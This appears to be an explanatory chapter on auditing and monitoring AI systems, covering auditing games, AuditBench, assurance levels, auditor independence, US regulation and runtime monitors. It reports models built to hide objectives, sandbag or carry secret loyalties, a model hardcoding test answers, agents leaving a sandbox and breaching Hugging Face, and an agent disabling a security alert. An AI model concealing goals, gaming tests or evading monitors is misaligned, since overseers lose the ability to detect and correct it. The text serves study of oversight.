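An auditor who can only query a model can estimate how each pixel of an image affects the output by changing one pixel at a time. For an image of 10,000 pixels, this takes 10,001 queries, including one for the unchanged image. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate all 10,000 effects in one backward pass. Text is harder because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Even so, Casper and colleagues point out that researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by computing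 them on open models and then reusing them.

Access to a model's internals might also help to show that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If a probe couldn't predict from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence, because the model would seem not to represent the difference. But a probe can also fail because it is too simple to detect information that is there.

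Developers have reason to fear that auditors will leak a model or its trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the opposing case. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but also identifies advantages: the auditor sees how the system actually behaves, the same method works whatever is inside the system, and the risk of a leak is lower. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access.

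How much an auditor can find from a model's outputs alone probably depends partly on the size of the system. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare from 25 facts, such as age and blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Letting it see the weights of two unflawed models barely improved its descriptions of them. An auditor can vary 25 inputs systematically, but can't do the same with every conversation a chatbot might have.

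Astra also reported many problems besides the planted ones. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, usually because the irregularity was real but too small to count. Anyone who received such an audit would have to check every finding before acting on it.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the flaw, so they can score the auditors. In an ordinary audit, a clean report could mean that the model is sound or that the auditors missed something.

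Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models that rate replies in training, and it didn't reveal this when asked. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and did not find it despite extensive efforts.

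This result supports Casper and colleagues, but four teams is a very small sample. Even if access had made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The successful teams had both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which they needed.

People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic therefore built an AI investigator that can start fresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the investigator solved the same game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when software pooled the findings of many runs. In single runs, it tended to fixate on an early idea. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, so these rates may overstate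 its ability.

Human auditors did badly in a game that AISI ran with other researchers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. After up to 160 person-hours with queries and probes, the team had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

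The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. However, this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

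Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it openly, and didn't accuse either of two harmless models.

### AuditBench

Games with one model or five can't show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models. Each is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and there are four differently trained versions for each behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.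 Asking the models about these behaviours rarely reveals them.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 investigations. One configuration was plain chat, and each of the others added a tool to it. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. This standard is generous, because wrong guesses weren't penalised. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

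| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. These methods may draw out information that the model would hide in an ordinary answer. They became much more effective when a helper model generated many varied inputs and collected the results. All three count as black-box methods, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them, so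 auditors would need more than the public product.

The five white-box tools helped with only some models. Among the models that were easier to question, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from example conversations. Among the models that were harder to question, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

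Some large effects don't show up in the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and plain chat revealed this in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features with readable labels, raised that to 8 because some labels mentioned AI governance and regulation. An activation oracle, a second model trained to answer questions about activations, raised it to 14. But text completion and prefilling with a helper each reached 15. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. User sampling with a helper succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

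At these success rates, a clean audit is only modest evidence that a model is sound. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and that the auditor never accuses a sound one. If the auditor finds a flaw with probability s, the chance that a model with a clean report has one anyway is

0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9)

This figure is 6.7% with plain chat and 4.5% with the best tool. For the hardest group, where success averaged 22.2% across tools, it is 8.0%, only slightly below the 10% before the audit.

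### When a tool finds evidence and the investigator misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool on its own by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't make the investigator more successful, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new.

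Some tools also distracted the investigator. Steering alters a model's activations to push its answers in some direction, and steering towards honesty often made models claim faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. When it read summaries of Petri's transcripts, the investigator questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

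In other cases the investigator had good evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A tool helps only if it produces evidence that the investigator can recognise. If it produces good evidence in 80% of audits and the investigator recognises that evidence 40% of the time, it leads to the answer in only 32% of audits. An investigator that neglects plain chat while using the tool may do worse than it would have without the tool. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a stronger model or a human expert might do better as the investigator. Still, a long list of tools in an audit report is weak evidence that the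 audit was thorough.

White-box tools should help most when a model's own account of its behaviour is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) tested this with 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten facts. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

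### Flaws that nobody planted

How researchers plant a flaw affects how easily auditors can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks in small models, and adjusted the training so the models showed each quirk about equally often. White-box tools still worked much better on some models than on others. They often did worst when the planting method resembled a normal part of a model's training, which suggests the usual planted flaws are unrealistically easy to find.

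Planted flaws can also make white-box tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant flaws often damages a model's general abilities, and that one common tool for reading activations worked better on models with less damage. Scores on planted flaws may therefore be too high or too low as a guide to commercial models.

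*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. The software gave models tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, flagged surprising replies, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 replies, stating that it returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the correct range was 2 to 11. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After the software renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies, so the names had evidently caused it.

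An AI predictor then read conversations like this one and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, didn't improve its judgements. This was true for both models studied and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw stands out because it often appears in the activations as a topic absent from the conversation. In the Gemma case, the cause was visible in the prompt, and the hard part was knowing that the names had produced the error. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. One tool described such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

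This result is good news for auditors with only black-box access. Anyone who can query a model can edit a prompt and see how the model's behaviour changes, and a full investigation costs about $1 to $2. But the test left out tools that alter activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment itself. It also covered only behaviour that a change to the prompt could explain. Access to internals may matter more for questions that no such edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested.

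### What the comparisons leave out

The poor results for white-box tools are a weak argument against giving auditors white-box access. The tools are immature, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of some of them in several stages before the investigator could use it. An auditor with the weights can also use every black-box method, including the ones that did best in AuditBench. Deeper access is therefore useful if it sometimes reveals a flaw that queries miss, even if queries find more flaws overall. It is harder to decide whether this justifies the cost and the risk of leaks, neither of which these experiments measured.

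Most of the experiments also left out training data, which may be more useful than activations for finding some flaws. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box methods almost never detected narrow planted loyalties unless the auditors knew what to look for, but checking the training data turned up the examples responsible.

None of the experiments tested what auditors could learn from a company's documents and staff, although accountability depends heavily on both. Casper and colleagues note that documents can show why a developer chose one design over another and how it responded to its own test results. Queries and activations can help auditors establish that a model misbehaves, but not whether anyone at the company knew. For example, no examination of GPT-5.6 Sol could have revealed that OpenAI's staff let testing continue after the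 June alert.

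## Who the auditors are, and whether audits change anything

A company's employees can find out how colleagues responded to an alert much more easily than an outsider can. Many large companies have internal auditors, who check the work of other departments and report to senior managers or the board. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a way to audit AI systems internally.

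### Auditors inside the company

The framework has five stages. The auditors establish what a system is for and whom it could harm, find out who is building each part, collect the documents that the company's rules require, test the system, and then weigh the risks and plan how to reduce them. If a shop did this before launching a refund agent, its auditors might discover while collecting documents that nobody had recorded why refunds under $500 needed no approval. The shop could then work out the reason before the agent paid anyone.

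Raji and colleagues argue that outsiders usually examine a system only after its release, when it may already have done harm. They also acknowledge that internal auditors may share their employer's interests.

| | The developer's own auditors | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Know the system and whom to ask, but may share the developers' assumptions | Bring experience from other companies and specialist fields, but see only what the developer shows them |
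| **Speed** | Can start during design and recommend delaying a release | Often start days before a release, or after it |
| **Independence** | The developer sets their pay and their tasks | Depends on who pays them and who controls their access |
| **Credibility** | The public has to trust the company's account of what they found | Others can rely on their conclusions, if the contract lets them publish freely |

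Internal auditors can also lose their jobs. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the framework, led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation, which she disputes. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. Whatever the merits of either case, the colleagues who stayed had a reason to be careful about what they wrote.

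*Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that internal auditors alone are not independent enough to give the public credible assurance. They may still prevent more harm than outsiders do, because they can get a problem fixed before anyone else knows about it.

### Four levels of assurance

An outside audit can mean a few days with a model or several years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels indicating how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

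| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions with filters on or off, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious gaps in safeguards | Practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | Already |
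| **2. Moderate** | Months. Some internals, samples of training data and logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Negligence, a company's selection of its most flattering test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| **3. High** | Years. All internals, staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large training runs that the company hadn't disclosed | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
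| **4. Very high** | Continuous. Several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper roughly estimates that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. It recommends level 1 for all developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Level 4 borrows from arms control and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

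Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which would gain from more auditing. The levels are still useful because they make a superficial audit easy to recognise. In late 2026, some audits of new models are shorter than level 1 requires. A company can reach level 2 by giving an auditor access to its records and staff for months, but levels 3 and 4 still depend on tools that nobody has shown to work at full scale, such as a reliable way to account for all the computing a company uses.

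### Why findings should expire

An audit's findings, like a record of clean test runs, apply only to the version tested. Suppose a developer releases an update every eight weeks, and an audit starts on release day and takes three weeks. The audit report then describes the model in use for only five weeks. If the next report comes a year after the first, the first is out of date for the other 47 weeks.

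*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower level if any of them changes materially. It also suggests that auditors examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use software to monitor the model's everyday behaviour.

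It is hard to say which changes are material enough to cancel a certificate. If every edit to an agent's instructions did, a company that edits them daily could never keep a valid certificate, but if only a new model name did, a developer could retrain a model heavily and keep its old one. Financial auditors have conventional thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on any.

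### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that combines internal and external auditing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor who also assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. In Bovens's terms, that committee is a forum, though it is inside the company.

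The accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. The accord was still a change of direction for the administration. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the leading evaluators because of their ideological leanings, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

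The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### Access, time and money

Anthropic had already gone further in mid-September by arranging for the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* calls this the field's first partnership of its kind, and OpenAI also plans to embed outside assessors. Embedded evaluators could have much of an internal auditor's knowledge and speed without being on the developer's staff.

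But Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. An evaluator who reports a serious flaw could hurt a product that colleagues are trying to sell. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies whose accounts they audit, but no equivalent rule covers AI evaluators.

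Evaluators can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that it relies on the companies for access to unreleased models and free computing, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some of their staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

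Companies also control the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got only four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and disclosed the shortfall.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. This would reduce the pressure on evaluators to please a particular company, but it wouldn't help those who need that company's permission to see its next model. A rule guaranteeing access would matter at least as much for groups like METR.

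### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside auditors also need employees who can speak to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. Balesni was told the reason was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The three believe the stated reasons were a pretext, and warn that their former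 colleagues are now afraid to speak.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with their letter's recommendation to keep working with outside evaluators.

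OpenAI has not published its evidence, so nobody outside the company can tell who is right. If the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI punished people for cooperating with an investigation it had agreed to. Even if OpenAI had good reason to act, employees who saw three colleagues leave without a public explanation may avoid auditors. An audit contract could reduce this problem by stating what staff may tell the auditor and appointing someone other than their manager to settle disputes about it.

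### New laws in California and a bill in Congress

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required audits for the largest developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In September 2026, he signed two milder laws.

One of them, SB 813, creates the status of independent verification organisation for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks, but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may take payment from the companies they assess if the payment doesn't depend on the result. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken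 reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise.

The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to sell audits of compliance with state AI law, and the state can remove those who break its independence rules. Legislators weakened one of those rules. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, although it also has a general ban on relationships likely to impair their objectivity.

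Newsom then brought some deadlines forward. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 instead of January 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Newsom also asked a panel of four experts for recommendations, and released them on 18 November. They would make independent testing compulsory. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists others:

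- the state would license auditors, and could revoke a licence
- it would consider assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose
- companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days
- whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees
- officials could order a dangerous model to shut down if its developer refused to act

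These are proposals, and only new legislation can put most of them into effect.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationwide. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the political commentator's newsletter *Amuse on X*, describes the bill's tiers. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The second check matters because a company could pass the first by following a bad plan.

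OpenAI supports the bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer doesn't think private audits are enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and would replace state safety laws such as California's with federal rules.

### Licensed verifiers and the lesson of the credit ratings

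California's panel and the FRONTIER Act both draw on an idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a member of that panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments would decide what level of risk is acceptable and require companies to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. These regulators would compete to find better methods, and any that failed to achieve the government's goals could lose its licence.

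The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argues for a similar system. In its July statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) reasons that AI changes too fast for a legislature to write the tests into law, while competing verifiers can keep improving them. Fathom's *The Missing Layer* adds that a deployer such as a hospital has to answer for what a model does to its patients, but didn't build the model and can't inspect it. Shared standards and independent checks would spare each hospital from inventing its own and give insurers some of the data they need to price the risk.

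The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks such a market would reward leniency, and in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government had approved these agencies too, but a strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for a lenient one came years later and never threatened its survival.

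Scholl expects buyers' incentives to be worse for AI than for housing. Home buyers want a strict fire inspection because they will live in the house, but the buyer of an AI service may prefer a lenient verifier, since most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Fathom's answer is that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves faulty. That threat is weak if the harm is rare. Suppose a lenient verifier approves a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. There is about a 90% chance that no disaster happens in ten years (0.99^10), and during that time the verifier's record looks as good as a strict competitor's. Regulators would have to check the verifier's work directly, for example by giving it models with planted flaws, as in the auditing games, and seeing how many it finds.

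The other obvious remedy is to stop companies from choosing their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

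The experiment made all these changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to recheck than a language model, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. The experiment is still good evidence that the problem Scholl describes comes largely from how companies hire auditors, which a law can change.

Scholl replies that random assignment removes the competition that was supposed to improve the methods, because a better verifier wins no extra business. But the regulator could restore that competition by giving more assignments to verifiers who find more planted flaws. Verifiers would then compete to impress the regulator instead of the developer. This would work only if the regulator could judge their work, so the government would still need its own experts under a licensing system.

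### Evidence that audits change companies

The best-known evidence that an AI audit can improve a product comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The study named the companies and reported that their software, which classified each face as male or female, made by far the most errors on women with darker skin.

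Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| **Face++** | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| **IBM** | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| **Amazon** | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
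| **Kairos** | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates on this group had fallen by between half and more than nine-tenths. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates similar to those the named companies had before the audit. This suggests that publicity led to the improvement, but without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell how much they had improved over the same period. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so some of their improvement may be specific to photographs like the ones in that test.

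New York City tried a legal duty instead. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software to screen job applicants to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias and publish a summary. The central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = share of a group that the software selects / share of the most-selected group

If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.72. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

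For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18, or fewer than one in 20. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using it or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

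For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who work under the law. They found that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered themselves exempt, and that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software suppliers. Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors who examined the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

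The face-analysis result is a poor guide to what audits can do for today's language models. That test covered one narrow task with agreed answers, anyone could submit photographs, and the companies could improve their results by training on more varied faces. A company that learns its chatbot sometimes deceives users may not know how to stop it. If the company trains the model to pass the auditor's test, the model may still deceive users outside the test, as the research on evaluation awareness suggests.

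The findings from New York and Gujarat carry over better because they concern people's incentives. A company that can decide whether an audit law covers it has the same reason to decide that it doesn't, whether it uses a simple scoring program or GPT-6. California's current law gives companies even more discretion, since it doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier.

### What happens after a finding

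Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using software that gets a bad ratio. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI work at Meta, sees this as a general weakness of audits. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

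Publicity is one such tool, and it worked on the face-analysis companies. It works less well if the contract lets a developer delay or edit the report. Customers can also respond to a bad report by refusing to buy, and insurers can respond by charging more. In a lawsuit, the report can be evidence that the developer knew about a problem, which makes the developer more likely to have to pay.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the proposal and contrasts it with the company's more tentative position in 2024. The FRONTIER Act provides for emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent, but Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government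 to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

Regulators would probably make more use of powers to act before a shutdown is needed. Most audit findings are not emergencies, and a regulator that can only shut down a product with a billion users will hesitate to act. If an auditor found that a filter missed a quarter of requests for help with cyberattacks, the regulator could give the developer 30 days to improve the filter, have the auditor retest it, and restrict the model's use for security work if it still failed.

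## Monitoring deployed systems and combining checks

An auditor might retest a filter after 30 days, but people use the product every day in between. Monitors cover that interval by checking a model's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions during use and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

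### From watching to responding

A monitor on the shop's refund agent could read the customer's messages, the agent's replies, its commands to the payment software, the reasoning it writes beforehand, or its activations. A shop that uses another company's model usually gets only some of these. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and that some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default.

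The monitor gives each action a score. A refund of $45 for a $45 headset might score 0.02, and a refund of $450 might score 0.9. The score can come from a simple rule, a probe, or a language model told what to look for. Any score above a chosen threshold triggers an alarm, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. When AISI built a monitor to detect cheating, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, AISI then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand.

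A person usually reviews the alarm, and the shop then decides how to respond. If the monitor checks an action before it happens, the software can hold the refund until someone approves it. Apollo Research sells Watcher, a monitor of this kind for agents that write code. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, a fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised one, which can block the action or ask a person to confirm it. If the monitor checks an action afterwards, the shop can only try to undo the damage. It can often cancel a payment that hasn't cleared, but it can't recall an email. It may also have to report the incident to a customer or regulator.

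Checking each action before an agent takes it slows the agent down, so many monitors review actions afterwards. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. By then an engineer might already have added the agent's code to the product. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week from a similar system.

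OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response, like a longer version of the probe cascades. Probes read the model's activations, a second model reviews its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole transcript to decide whether a person should step in. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through this system. In the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

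When OpenAI expanded the system, it already knew what the July agents had done, so the replay was an easy test. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration, the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But that is only one case, and any incident the monitor missed would be absent from OpenAI's account. A fast alarm also doesn't guarantee a good response, since OpenAI's staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

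OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its monitoring. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and disabled a security alert because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notices.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

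| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| **No alarm** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that an alarm is correct is 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9%. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the shop has to pay for 841 hours of work to find 95 harmful actions. Reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for each true one will probably also start dismissing alarms without looking closely.

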